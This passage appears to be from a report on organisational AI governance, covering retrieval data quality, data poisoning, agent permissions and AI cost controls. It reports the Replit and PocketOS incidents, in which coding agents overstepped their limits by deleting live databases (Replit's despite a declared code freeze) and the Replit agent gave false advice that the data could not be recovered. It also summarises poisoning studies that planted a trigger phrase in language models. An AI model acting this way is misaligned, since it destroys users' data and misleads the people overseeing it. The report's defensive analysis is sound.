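Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, later ran similar experiments on systems that retrieve documents, testing what happens when the collection a model searches contains outdated facts alongside current ones. The old facts substantially reduced accuracy, and sometimes misled models even when the current information was also available. When this year's lending policy is added to the assistant's library, someone therefore also has to remove last year's or clearly mark it as out of date.

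A library can also lack the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren et al., 2025) separated cases where the retrieved text contained enough information to answer the question from cases where it did not. Gemma, a small open model from Google, answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly with no retrieved text and 66.1% incorrectly with insufficient text. Loosely related documents seem to have made it guess more often. Newer and larger models may be better at declining when they lack the answer, but an organisation can easily test this by asking its assistant questions that its documents do not answer.

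An attacker can change an AI system's answers with very little text. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou and colleagues (2025) added five malicious passages for each question they targeted to a collection of millions, and got the answer they wanted about 90% of the time. Because they targeted specific questions, the result is weak evidence about ordinary errors, but it suggests that a bank should control who can add documents to the library.

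Training data is also vulnerable. In a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained language models of four sizes from scratch on text that included some poisoned documents. About 250 of these were enough to make even the largest model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase, although it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A huge training set therefore may not dilute a small amount of bad data. The study tested only a fairly harmless behaviour, in models far smaller than today's leading ones.

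### Controls on data

Most data controls are older than AI. EisnerAmper's *COSO Released GenAI Governance Guidance* (2026) reports that COSO recommends starting them when data first enters a system, with a record of the data's origin, sensitivity and permitted uses. The main controls might work as follows for the bank's delivery dates.

A named data owner decides what the field means and who may use it, and the supplier must tell that person before changing the format. Without a named owner, the supplier might tell an IT help desk that doesn't know about the dispute model.

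Validation rules check data automatically as it arrives. For example, the bank could stop the feed if more than 2% of delivery dates were blank or any were in the future. Rules are good at catching missing and impossible values but bad at catching plausible errors, and no simple rule would have caught a single man recorded as a married woman.

Lineage is a record of where data came from and how it changed. It lets investigators trace a wrong refusal back to the supplier's file that caused it, then find every other model that used the file. Small details in the record can help rescue flawed data. Two people interviewed by Sambasivan and colleagues had collected data in a Nordic ocean environment that they had little chance of visiting again. When they later found a problem in the data, a note recording the time of a lunch break helped them save a large part of it.

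With version control, the bank keeps dated copies of its data and records which copy it used to train each model. The same practice lets the bank withdraw an old lending policy from the assistant's library on the day the new one takes effect.

Personal data is hard to delete completely. If a customer has the right to have her records erased, the bank may need to remove them from backups, the assistant's search index and saved conversations as well as the original database. A model trained on the records may still contain traces of them, and the only sure way to remove those traces is to retrain the model without the records. Keeping unnecessary personal data out of training is far easier than removing it later.

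### How an assistant exposes badly protected files

Suppose a manager saved a salary spreadsheet four years ago in a folder that everyone at the company could open. Nobody noticed, because finding it would have meant browsing through thousands of folders. The company then introduces an AI assistant that can search every file its user is allowed to open. When an employee asks what people in her job usually earn, the assistant summarises the spreadsheet.

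An AI assistant can follow file permissions exactly and still expose a file that was protected only by being hard to find. A good search tool removes that protection for every such file at once. Microsoft's Copilot for office software, for example, shows users only what they already have permission to see.

Some assistants search through their own account, which has access to nearly everything, instead of the user's. This is more dangerous because a user's question can bring up files that the company had protected properly, unless another control filters the results.

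Before launch, the company can look for sensitive files that large groups can open, ask the owners to restrict them, and block the assistant from the most exposed folders until they do. It can also log in as a junior employee and ask the assistant about salaries, redundancies and medical leave. But if the company blocks too much, the assistant may give outdated answers. For example, if it can't access the current expenses policy, it may use an old copy in somebody's project folder.

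### Executives' trust in AI accuracy

In May 2026 the software company Workiva surveyed 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, including 847 senior executives. According to its report, *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026), 84% of executives were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output without human review. Yet 26% said internal audits had found AI errors that reached the board or people outside the company, and only 11% considered their data good enough for AI.

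The first and last figures are the hardest to reconcile, because they imply that at least 73% of executives were confident in the output without thinking their data was sufficient. But Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* reports that 39% were only "somewhat confident", while 45% were very confident. The question was about annual reports, which companies tend to check more carefully than most documents. FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny* adds that confidence was lower, at 76%, among practitioners, who may see more of the mistakes.

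The confident executives may still be right despite the 26% figure. The two groups could overlap by as little as ten percentage points, and one bad figure in a board paper counts the same as a hundred in published accounts. A company with no internal audit of its AI would have found no errors, so some of the 26% may have better controls than companies outside that group.

Workiva's chief accounting officer, Junko Swain, told Accounting Today that she would be surprised if poor data were unrelated to the errors. She may be right, but a language model can also misread good accounts, and the published figures do not show what caused the errors. Workiva sells software for traceable financial reporting, so it benefits if companies blame their data.

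### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for the data behind high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The duties fall mainly on developers, and for the listed high-risk uses they start to apply in December 2027. A developer that trains a model must:

- document where the data came from, how it was collected and how staff labelled and cleaned it;
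- state what the data is supposed to measure, and assess whether there is enough of it;
- look for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them;
- identify gaps in the data and decide how to deal with them.

The law requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for its purpose. The data must also reflect the place and setting in which people will use the system. The law sets no maximum error rate.

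A lender that trained a scoring model on the German loans would struggle to comply, because it could not explain how the loan amounts were altered, test properly for bias between men and women, or argue that borrowers from 1974 resemble today's. Most of these problems would show up in the documentation, before anyone tested the model's accuracy.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers data for training, validating and testing models. An outdated policy document that an assistant retrieves is none of these, so it probably falls outside the article. The Act's other duties on accuracy and on deployers' input data may still apply. The rules therefore fit traditional scoring models better than they fit the assistants that many companies now use.

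### Is poor data the main reason AI projects fail?

People who sell data products often blame AI failures on poor data, and usually give a percentage. The most common claim is that 85% of AI projects fail because of poor data. It seems to come from a February 2018 press release in which the research firm Gartner predicted that 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" through 2022 because of bias in data, algorithms or the teams managing them. This was a forecast, not a count of failed projects. Data was also only one of the three causes it named, and a project can give some erroneous results without failing.

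In a newer forecast, from February 2025, Gartner predicted that organisations would abandon 60% of AI projects "unsupported by AI-ready data" through 2026. Because the forecast covers only projects that lack suitable data, it cannot show what share of all AI failures is due to data. Gartner published it alongside a survey of 1,203 data management leaders, in which 63% said their organisation lacked the right data practices for AI or were unsure whether it had them. That figure measures how prepared the leaders thought their organisations were, not what happened to their projects.

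Studies that asked more open-ended questions about causes tend to put data second. The research organisation RAND interviewed 65 experienced data scientists and engineers for a 2024 report on why AI projects fail. They most often blamed leaders for misunderstanding or miscommunicating the problem AI was supposed to solve, and next most often a lack of suitable data. Engineers may be inclined to blame their managers, but they also work with the data every day and would notice if it were very poor.

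Executives seem to agree that organisational problems matter more than data problems. Alareqi (2026), in *3 deliberate moves for businesses to maintain trust in AI decisions*, cites a 2026 Gartner survey of senior business leaders in which 59% of AI pilots did not reach production, mainly because of organisational constraints. Alareqi wrote the article for Incorta, a data analytics company, which would have gained more from a finding that blamed data. Stopping a pilot is not always a failure, since pilots are meant to test whether an idea works.

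In Workiva's survey, 27% of executives said poor data had significantly blocked the use of AI in key workflows. Poor data is therefore a common obstacle, but far from the main cause of failure.

The causes also overlap. If a hospital abandons a diagnostic model because nurses had no time to label the images properly, one person may blame the data and another may blame the managers. Sambasivan and colleagues would call it a data cascade that began with conflicting rewards. A fair test would compare abandoned projects with successful ones at similar organisations, using records made before anyone knew the outcome. If the successful projects had started with equally poor data, the difference would lie in whether anybody had the time, money and authority to fix it.

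## How are AI agents, unapproved tools and suppliers kept under control?

Inventories, validation and approval work best when an organisation knows which AI systems it has and those systems change little after approval. AI agents choose their own steps, so a reviewer cannot examine everything an agent will do before approving it. Unapproved tools, or shadow AI, never reach a reviewer, and a supplier can change a model after its review.

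In a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

### Ordinary controls for agents

Most controls on agents are long-standing controls on access to computer systems. The bank might apply them as follows to the agent it wants to use for card disputes and refunds.

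An AI agent that issues refunds for a bank should have its own account. If it used a clerk's login, the records would list its refunds under the clerk's name, it would have all of her access, and the bank could not cut it off without locking her out too.

An AI agent should have only the access its task requires. For example, an agent that handles disputed card payments needs to read the claim and the payment and refund the card used, but it doesn't need to change addresses or delete anything. When an agent works on behalf of an employee, it should be able to open only what both the agent and the employee are allowed to open.

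If a bank's AI agent can refund at most $200 at a time and make at most 150 refunds a day, it cannot wrongly pay out more than $30,000 in a day. The limit holds whether the cause is a misread email, a fraudster or a change to the model, so the bank doesn't have to predict how the agent will fail. A cap on the agent's computing costs works similarly.

**Separate environments.** Developers should build and test the agent on a copy of the system that has no connection to real accounts.

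**Human approval.** IMDA, Singapore's authority for media and digital technology, recommends in its framework for agents that a person approve high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also recommends regular audits of this oversight, because people tend to trust automated systems too much. The bank could occasionally add to the approval queue a refund it knows is wrong and see whether anyone rejects it.

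The payment system should keep a log of the agent's actions that the agent cannot alter. The agent's own summary is a poor substitute for this log.

An AI agent should have a **stop switch** that cancels its access and any actions still waiting, instead of sending it a message asking it to stop. Staff also need to know what the agent left half-finished, such as a refund it paid but did not record.

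Security agencies broadly support this approach. In May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) published guidance on agents with another US agency and those of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In the announcement, CISA warns that agents can gain more access than they should, behave unexpectedly and leave gaps in accountability. Companies that develop AI have had trouble with their own agents taking unintended actions, so the problem is not limited to inexperienced users.

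### The Replit case

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes software from a user's descriptions. Nine days into the project, the agent deleted the live database even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing in the app should change. The database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

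According to SaaStr, Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to make changes. The agent then told him that he could not recover the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it himself.

When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had panicked after its database queries returned nothing. This reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of its behaviour that has little connection to the actual cause.

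Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced several changes within days. Each addressed a different step:

| What failed | What Replit changed | How much this helps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could alter live data, because the app used one database for both development and live use | Separate databases, with the agent confined to the development one | Prevents the same deletion even if the agent tries it |
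| The freeze was only an instruction to the agent | A planning mode, in which the agent can discuss the app without changing it | Makes discussion safe, but does not enforce a freeze once the user leaves that mode |
| The agent gave false advice about recovery | Access for the agent to Replit's own documentation | Makes false advice less likely |
| Lemkin nearly gave up on data that he could recover | Better snapshots of the whole project, which the user can restore with one click | Limits the damage from any deletion |

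The first change is by far the most important because it limits what the model has permission to do, so it doesn't depend on the model following a written instruction. After the changes, SaaStr still regarded the lack of an enforceable code freeze as a serious problem.

According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and can only read a copy of it. The agent can still affect live data indirectly. If it removes a column from the development database, that column is also removed from the live one when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could destroy data, offers a trial on a copy and waits for the user's approval, so the protection depends partly on whether the user reads the warning.

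The Stack, a technology news site, was sceptical of Lemkin's story. It pointed out that he had not published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, that Replit's introductory guide already explained how to undo changes, and that the "production" database belonged to a hastily built pet project. These are good reasons to doubt that the case was a business disaster, but they matter less when choosing controls, because Replit's chief executive confirmed that the agent had deleted live data while working in a development session.

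Accounts of the incident differ even on basic facts. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a public incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, refers to permanent data loss, but Lemkin got the data back.

### When a stop switch is too slow

A similar failure did more harm in April 2026. PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms, was using the coding agent Cursor, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the founder said the agent deleted the live database and its backups. The cloud provider, Railway, had allowed a single command to delete both. The outage lasted 30 hours.

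No employee could realistically notice the problem and use a stop switch within nine seconds. A switch is useful against harm that builds up, such as a series of wrong refunds. The organisation has to block sudden, irreversible actions beforehand or make them reversible. It can keep backups under a separate account that the agent cannot access, or choose a provider that delays deletion. Replit, for example, now keeps a removed live database for seven days before deleting it permanently.

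These two cases show how such deletions happen, but not how often. Thousands of companies may give agents similar access without losing anything, but the press doesn't report those cases.

### How much AI already works without approval

A November 2026 survey from the IT consultancy Avanade suggests that many companies let AI act without routine human approval, according to Gadgets Magazine's *79 PERCENT OF APAC FIRMS SAY AI SPENDING IS TOO INCREMENTAL* (2026). The research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 3,600 business decision-makers in 11 markets, all at companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

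For five kinds of AI, Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, gives the combined share of respondents who chose one of two answers about their teams' systems. One was that the systems follow set rules and nobody routinely reviews what they do, and the other was that they carry a process through to the end without a person approving it. The share was 59% for chatbots and virtual agents, 54% for standalone generative tools, and 56% each for predictive models, language processing and robotic process automation (software that repeats fixed office tasks).

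Pogorelec's article describes these answers without printing the full question. The two answers cover very different situations, from a system that sorts emails under fixed rules to one that settles insurance claims alone. The result for robotic process automation is odd, because companies buy that software so that nobody has to approve each step. Respondents may have understood "review" in different ways. A system that works without routine review can also still have controls, since the refund agent's $30,000 limit would apply even if no one reviewed any refunds.

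By contrast, *Bounded Autonomy*, a survey by the software marketplace G2, found that 77% of respondents kept sensitive work under mandatory human approval, while 42% let agents run core workflows unsupervised. Both surveys could be right, because the same company may let AI answer routine questions alone but require a person to approve payments.

In Avanade's survey, 87% said their organisation needs a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. The same share said AI projects need faster authorisation, and 91% of that group also wanted more effective controls, so at least 79% of all respondents wanted both. The two aims can be compatible. A company could approve a tool for summarising public documents in an hour and spend the time saved reviewing an agent that issues refunds.

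The 87% is weak evidence that existing controls fail, because nearly everyone can agree that something needs to be better. More specific answers are more informative. Among respondents whose companies had deployed or scaled AI quickly, 46% reported security, privacy, regulatory or compliance problems, and 25% reported losing visibility, control or track of agents' permissions. These figures are managers' own accounts, and the published results do not show whether companies that moved more slowly had fewer problems.

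Avanade sells AI consulting, and its chief executive used the survey to argue that most companies use AI to improve their business models when they should use it to replace them. Avanade would benefit if those companies undertook larger projects, whether or not their controls improved.

### Finding unapproved tools

An organisation can find some shadow AI by checking its network records, lists of installed software and employees' expense claims. An anonymous survey, or a promise not to punish anyone who comes forward, may reveal tools that these records miss. Unapproved agents are a more serious problem than unapproved chatbots because they may act through an employee's account. A quarter of the large US companies surveyed by EY (2026) could not detect unapproved agents.

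Organisations seem increasingly unsure whether their employees use unapproved AI. In a survey of 750 respondents for Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), 17.6% did not know whether their organisation's employees were using unapproved generative AI, up from 6.3% in 2025. The change may not be entirely bad, since some organisations that were confident in 2025 were probably wrong. AvePoint, which commissioned the survey, sells software for managing data and AI.

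Once the organisation knows what people use and why, it can offer an approved alternative. If staff use a public chatbot to translate customers' letters, a translation tool under a suitable contract would meet the same need. The approved tool has to be easy to get and nearly as good as the chatbot, because an employee who must answer a letter today will not wait six weeks for a licence.

Organisations can restrict AI tools without banning them completely. A hospital might let staff use any chatbot to reword a public leaflet, allow only one approved tool for internal documents, and keep patient records out of all of these tools. Software can also warn or block employees who try to send certain kinds of data to an outside service.

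### Do bans reduce use or hide it?

There seems to be no good study of whether workplace bans reduce the use of AI. This is hard to study because a company's own records would look much the same whether a ban reduced use or led employees to hide it.

Suppose 400 employees use an unapproved chatbot on the company's network, and the number falls to 50 after a ban. If the other 350 stopped, the ban cut use by 88%. If 300 of them carried on elsewhere, it cut use by only 12.5%, and the company can no longer see most of the remaining use. An anonymous survey before and after the ban could help distinguish these cases, especially if the company introduced the ban in some departments first.

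The closest evidence on workplace bans comes from Italy, where the data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked nationwide for about a month in 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found a significant increase in the use of tools for getting around internet blocks. Some people therefore kept trying to use ChatGPT, but the study did not establish how many stopped. Employers can also discipline staff, which may make a workplace ban more effective or make employees hide their use more carefully.

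In Avanade's survey, a manager at a Canadian healthcare company wrote that "blocking access doesn't work" and admitted to uploading company information to an AI app despite understanding the security implications. One person's comment can't show how most people behave, but it suggests that some people who ignore the rules already understand the risk, so more training would not necessarily change their behaviour.

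The case for offering staff approved alternatives also rests mostly on reasoning rather than evidence. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Governance* (2025) argues that formal governance gives staff less reason to bypass the security department. Its survey found that 65% of organisations with comprehensive policies were training staff on AI tools, compared with 27% of those with partial guidelines. But the article doesn't report how much unapproved AI use either group had. I would still try an approved tool before a complete ban, because it lets the company see more of the AI use.

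### What to ask of a supplier

A contract can deal with some of the risk that a supplier will change a model remotely. For the refund agent, the bank might ask for:

- notice of model changes, and the right to stay on the old version for some months;
- a ban on training other models with its customers' data;
- prompt notice of security incidents and of new subcontractors;
- access to the records it needs to investigate a failure;
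- the return and deletion of its data when the contract ends.

IMDA recommends that organisations clearly define responsibilities among their own staff and with outside vendors. A large bank can negotiate these terms, while a small firm usually has to accept the vendor's standard contract.

A supplier's notice of a change is useful only if the customer acts on it. According to its documentation, Replit is moving customers' development databases to its own infrastructure, and each database moves automatically when the customer next opens the project. Most customers don't need to do anything, but some have to edit their code or reset passwords. In June 2026 Replit also shut down older databases that several apps shared, and it advises customers on what to do if a published app stopped working. A customer who did not know that an app used a shared database could easily have ignored the warning.

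### Testing a new version locally

The bank should test each new version on its own cases before using it, because the supplier's tests probably did not include card disputes. It could keep 500 old claims with carefully checked answers for this purpose. If the current model gets 470 right and the new one gets 472, the new one may have corrected 21 mistakes and made 19 new ones. If 15 of the new mistakes involve cancelled flights, the bank should not use the new model for those claims, even though its overall score is higher.

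A smaller daily test can detect changes the supplier did not announce. The bank would first need to measure how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

### What a buyer still cannot see

Testing a bought model shows how it handles the test cases, but the buyer usually cannot examine its training data or the supplier's hidden instructions to it. Under SR 26-2, banks are still expected to validate the models they buy. The supplier may also depend on other companies the buyer has never heard of.

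The weakness may lie outside the model. Lemkin's team had never imagined that the experimental and live versions of the app shared a database. PocketOS had backups, but they were not protected from the command that deleted the original data. No test of the language model would have revealed either fault. A buyer can ask where its backups are and who can delete them, then try to restore one, but it is harder to know what to ask about a design that nobody has described.

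An exit plan helps the buyer deal with price rises, a supplier's bankruptcy and unforeseen problems. The bank would keep its own copies of the agent's instructions, logs and test claims, and try a second supplier's model on the same 500 cases. It would also need enough staff to handle urgent claims during the switch. Keeping a second model ready costs money, and instructions written for one model may work badly with another, so the bank might do this only for systems it could not suspend for a week.

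## How do organisations control what AI costs?

AI suppliers increasingly charge by the token, as Forrester's *Dollars And Sense At FinOps X 2026* describes, so a customer can get an unexpected bill even when the supplier keeps to its contract. Office software has commonly had a fixed price per user, so a company with 1,000 licences at $30 a month each knew that it would pay $360,000 a year. Some suppliers combine the two. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, for example, requires a licence that starts at $30 a month and charges for use on top, according to 张 in *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流"*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

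### Why AI bills are hard to predict

When a company pays for AI by usage, spending can grow without anyone approving a purchase, as PYMNTS's *Finance Teams Are Done Flying Blind on AI Costs* (2026) points out. An employee who already has access to a model can increase spending just by giving it more work.

Agents make the amount of work harder to guess. A simple chatbot calls its model once for each question. A coding agent that is fixing a bug calls the model again after each file it reads and each test it runs, and nobody knows beforehand whether that will take 12 calls or 120. The model keeps no memory of earlier calls, so the agent's software sends most of the history again each time. Databricks' *Managing AI Coding Costs at Scale* (2026) notes that the user's own request ends up as a negligible part of the input. The rest is files, tool results and company instructions. (Databricks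 is a data and AI company that sells tools for controlling this spending.)

Annual budgets for AI can go out of date quickly. Gergely spoke to people at 15 businesses for *The Pulse*, a newsletter about software engineering. At one start-up, monthly spending per developer had risen from about $200 to about $3,000 in half a year. At another company, one person spent around $10,000 in a week because of a technical mistake.

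Lower token prices don't necessarily reduce bills. IDC's *Tokenmaxxing Is Dead. The Governance Gap Isn’t* (2026) cites a fintech firm's data showing that the average token price fell by about half in a year, and argues that cheaper tokens encouraged more use. Ramp, which sells spending software, reported in July that its customers' token spending had grown 20.7-fold since June 2025, according to PYMNTS. That figure may include spending by new customers, and Ramp published it while launching a product to control token costs.

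### What one task costs

For a task in which every call is about the same size:

cost per task = calls × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Suppose a coding agent fixes a bug in 40 calls, each with 30,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. TechRadar's *Tokenmaxxing* gives the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, each call costs 30 cents for input and 5 cents for output, so the task costs 40 × $0.35 = $14. Input makes up $12 of that, even though an output token costs five times as much as an input token. An engineer with a monthly cap of $1,500 could run 107 such tasks, or about five per working day.

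The 30,000 is an average, because the history grows as the agent works. If the first call has 10,500 input tokens and each later call adds 1,000, the average over 40 calls is 30,000. If the agent gets stuck and needs 80 calls, the average rises to 50,000 and the task costs $44, about three times as much as with 40 calls.

One of the two main ways to make the same task cheaper is routing, which sends easier calls to a cheaper model. If 28 of the 40 calls go to a model at a tenth of the price, the task costs 12 × $0.35 + 28 × $0.035 = $5.18.

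The other is to reuse stored input, usually called prompt caching. The supplier keeps text that the model has already processed and charges less when the agent sends it again. Suppose 27,000 of the 30,000 input tokens in every call after the first are repeats, and the supplier charges a tenth of the normal price for them. Those calls cost 10.7 cents each, and the whole task costs $4.52. Suppliers may charge extra for storing the text, and a 25% surcharge on newly stored input would add about 37 cents to the total.

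| How the agent runs the task | Cost | Tasks within $1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive model for all 40 calls | $14.00 | 107 |
| Cheaper model for 28 calls | $5.18 | 289 |
| Expensive model for all 40 calls, reusing stored input | $4.52 | 331 |
| One switch to the cheaper model after 12 calls, reusing stored input | $1.85 | 810 |

The two savings can interfere, because one model cannot use input stored for another. If a router switched models so often that the agent could never reuse stored input, the task would cost $5.18, more than using the expensive model throughout with stored input. Databricks reports that fairly simple changes to caching and to its agents' software cut token use and costs by almost 50%, and that it noticed no loss of quality.

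### From leaderboards to spending caps

Until early 2026, some large companies encouraged employees to use as many tokens as possible, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". Meta's "Claudeonomics" leaderboard covered more than 85,000 employees and listed the 250 heaviest users, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. *Token狂欢退潮后的企业现实*, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that employees competed for titles such as "Token Legend" and that some had agents do hours of pointless research to climb the ranking.

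Meta's staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, puts the cost at around $900 million. SemiAnalysis estimates nearly $50,000 per employee per year at list prices, or about $350 million a month for 85,000 people. The estimates probably differ because they assume different shares of output and stored input. Token counts are therefore a poor measure of cost and an even worse measure of usefulness.

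According to 张, Amazon had a leaderboard too, but dropped it after finding that employees were wasting computing power to improve their rank. Landymore (2026) adds in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* that Meta had also considered AI use in performance reviews. Employees responded sensibly to both incentives, since they gained from using tokens and did not pay for them.

Uber is the best-known case of overspending. In April 2026 its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, admitted that the company had already spent its AI budget for the year. Thoughtworks attributes this mainly to Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, whose use spread from 32% to 84% of Uber's 5,000 engineers in four months. Heavy users cost $500 to $2,000 a month each. Accounts differ on whether the budget covered all of Uber's AI or only its coding tools.

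Uber then limited every employee to $1,500 a month for each coding agent, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). Spending on one tool does not count towards the limit for another, and Uber reportedly considers exceptions case by case.

The software developer Simon Willison finds neither Uber's overspending nor its cap unreasonable. In *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, a comment on Bloomberg's report, Willison (2026) points out that Uber would have set its budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. He calculates that an engineer with two tools could spend $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay package of Uber's software engineers in the US.

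A cap on each person only loosely limits the company's total spending, though. If all 5,000 engineers reached the limit on two tools, Uber would pay $180 million a year. The range for heavy users suggests that most engineers would stay well below the limit.

*Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AT&T, Meta and Walmart were also restricting AI use by June. In October, Apple cut some engineers' daily allowance from $300 to $200, according to *Apple tightens the purse strings on employee AI use* (Pandey, 2026). The table adds several limits that SemiAnalysis collected and shows how many of the $14 tasks from the example above each limit would pay for.

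| Organisation | Limit per person | Number of $14 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture | $29 a month from central funds, more from project budgets | 2 a month before project funding |
| A large US aerospace and defence manufacturer | $250 a month | 17 a month |
| One of the largest drug companies | $500 a month, or $1,000 in special cases | 35 or 71 a month |
| Uber | $1,500 a month for each coding agent | 107 a month for each agent |
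| Workday and Stripe | About $2,000 a month | About 142 a month |
| Apple (some engineers) | $200 a day | 14 a day |

Accenture's figure comes from a leaked memo, and the company denies having set a firm limit. *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026) defends the design, which gives everyone a small allowance and charges the remaining AI costs to clients' projects.

Spending caps seem common among heavy users of AI but far from universal. Most of the 50 or more companies that SemiAnalysis spoke to had hard caps, while about half of Gergely's respondents had decided not to restrict spending. Neither sample is representative, and SemiAnalysis did part of its research at a Databricks conference.

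The highest AI bills are unusual. Constantin reports that the most AI-intensive firms spend $7,500 per employee per month, or $90,000 a year. SemiAnalysis gives the same annual figure for the top 1% of Ramp's customers. The median Ramp customer spent $136 per employee in a year.

### Who watches the bill

FinOps is the practice of tracking, allocating and managing spending on cloud computing, software and AI. In the Linux Foundation's *State of FinOps Survey* (2026), 98% of 1,192 respondents said they were managing AI spending, up from 31% two years earlier. CIO Dive reports that the figure for 2025 was 63%, and that 58% of respondents named AI cost management as a skill their team wanted.

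The FinOps Foundation, a trade association, surveyed people who already do this work, at companies that together spend more than $83 billion a year on cloud computing. The 98% figure therefore suggests that nearly all FinOps teams now deal with AI. It doesn't show how many companies have such a team, or whether the teams can prevent overspending.

IDC found that engineers typically notice unusual costs as they happen but cannot change the budget. Finance staff can, but they may not learn of the problem until the invoice arrives weeks later. CIO Dive reports that 78% of FinOps teams answer to the chief technology or information officer and only 8% to the chief financial officer. Reporting to a technology or information chief puts a team close to the engineers whose choices determine the cost, but also under the executive whose department spends much of the money. IDC recommends naming one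 accountable owner for each use of AI before spending begins.

Most overspending may be modest. In an IDC survey of organisations in the Middle East, Türkiye and Africa, 61% had exceeded their 2025 budget for AI in the cloud, but 83% of those overruns were below 15%. So about one organisation in ten overspent by 15% or more. IDC credits early governance for this, but the published figures include no comparison between organisations with and without it.

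### The tools of cost control

Cost control starts with allocation, which means recording the person, team and project behind each AI call. A company that receives one bill for a shared account cannot tell spending on a valuable project from spending on an agent left running by mistake. One large US airline goes further and treats tokens as a project expense, according to 龙. If a project is expected to bring in $10 million, the finance team might approve $1 million of total spending, and the project team decides how much of that to spend on tokens.

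An alert warns someone that spending is approaching a limit, while a hard cap stops spending at the limit. *AI cost management and governance*, documentation from the data company Snowflake, describes budgets that can send notifications or trigger automatic actions. Snowflake lets customers revoke access to its CoWork assistant once spending passes the limit.

A hard cap can still allow some overspending if the software checks spending periodically rather than before every call, as Snowflake's does for CoWork. Suppose a faulty program starts 100 agents and each spends $14 every ten minutes. They would cost $8,400 an hour, so a system that checked hourly could exceed its limit by that much. An alert would limit spending even less if it was emailed on a Saturday and nobody read it until Monday.

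Routing can be as simple as changing the default model. One software company of about 2,000 people told Gergely that this had cut its costs by 30%. Another resets the tool to the cheaper model each time a developer starts it, so anyone who wants the expensive one has to choose it again.

A cheaper model can save only a limited amount. *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (Blake, 2026) gives the price of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 as $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, a hundredth of the prices in the example. Using it for the 28 easier calls would reduce the cost of the task from $5.18 to $4.30. Even if those calls were free, the 12 hard calls would still cost $4.20, so after a certain point, reducing the number of hard calls saves more.

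Requiring approval before launch can stop an organisation from deploying a design that costs too much. Suppose the bank's proposed agent for card disputes would also need 40 calls per claim. At $14 per claim, 50,000 claims a year would cost $700,000. Staff who cost $40 an hour and take 20 minutes per claim could do the same work for about $667,000. With routing, the agent would cost $259,000. The bank could learn this from a trial of 100 claims, before building anything around the more expensive version. In the FinOps survey, advice on costs before launch was one of the features respondents most wanted from their tools.

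The most informative measure is the cost per useful result, including the time people spend checking the output. Suppose the expensive model costs $14 per bug fix, an engineer spends $20 worth of time reviewing each fix, and 80 of 100 fixes are good enough to use. Each useful fix then costs ($14 + $20) ÷ 0.8 = $42.50. The routed version costs $25.18 per attempt, including review, so it is cheaper per useful fix if at least 60 of 100 are good enough to use.

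That calculation assumes the engineer catches the bad fixes. One e-commerce company told Gergely that it bans cheaper models for coding because a slight error in its live software could mean hours of work. According to Blake, AT&T used routing to cut the cost of coding and other advanced tasks by up to 56%, with a 2% drop in quality. The article does not explain how AT&T measured quality, and a 2% drop could be trivial or very expensive depending on what went wrong.

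### Do caps reduce waste or useful work?

The clearest reason to cap AI spending is the risk of accidental overspending. Databricks co-founder Patrick Wendell said some companies had accidentally spent tens of millions of dollars in a month, according to Axios' *Databricks rolls out AI spend controls* (2026). He was promoting a product that prevents this, but even a much smaller accident would justify some limit on unattended agents.

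Caps may also improve habits. dbt Labs, which makes software for preparing data, argues that they discipline engineers who are learning to build agents to try the obvious savings before spending more money on a problem. An IT director Gergely interviewed described colleagues using the most expensive settings for trivial tasks, which seems like the kind of waste a cap would discourage.

The objection to a cap is that it stops useful tasks as well as wasteful ones. At a pay package of $330,000 a year, an Uber engineer costs about $160 an hour, so a $14 task pays for itself if it saves her more than about five minutes. If a strict cap blocks the 108th task of the month, and that task would have saved her an hour, the company loses about $145. Employees can reach low caps very early. Some heavy users at the aerospace manufacturer used up their $250 in four days, and a finance company told Gergely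 that employees were using up limits of about $100 in three to five working days.

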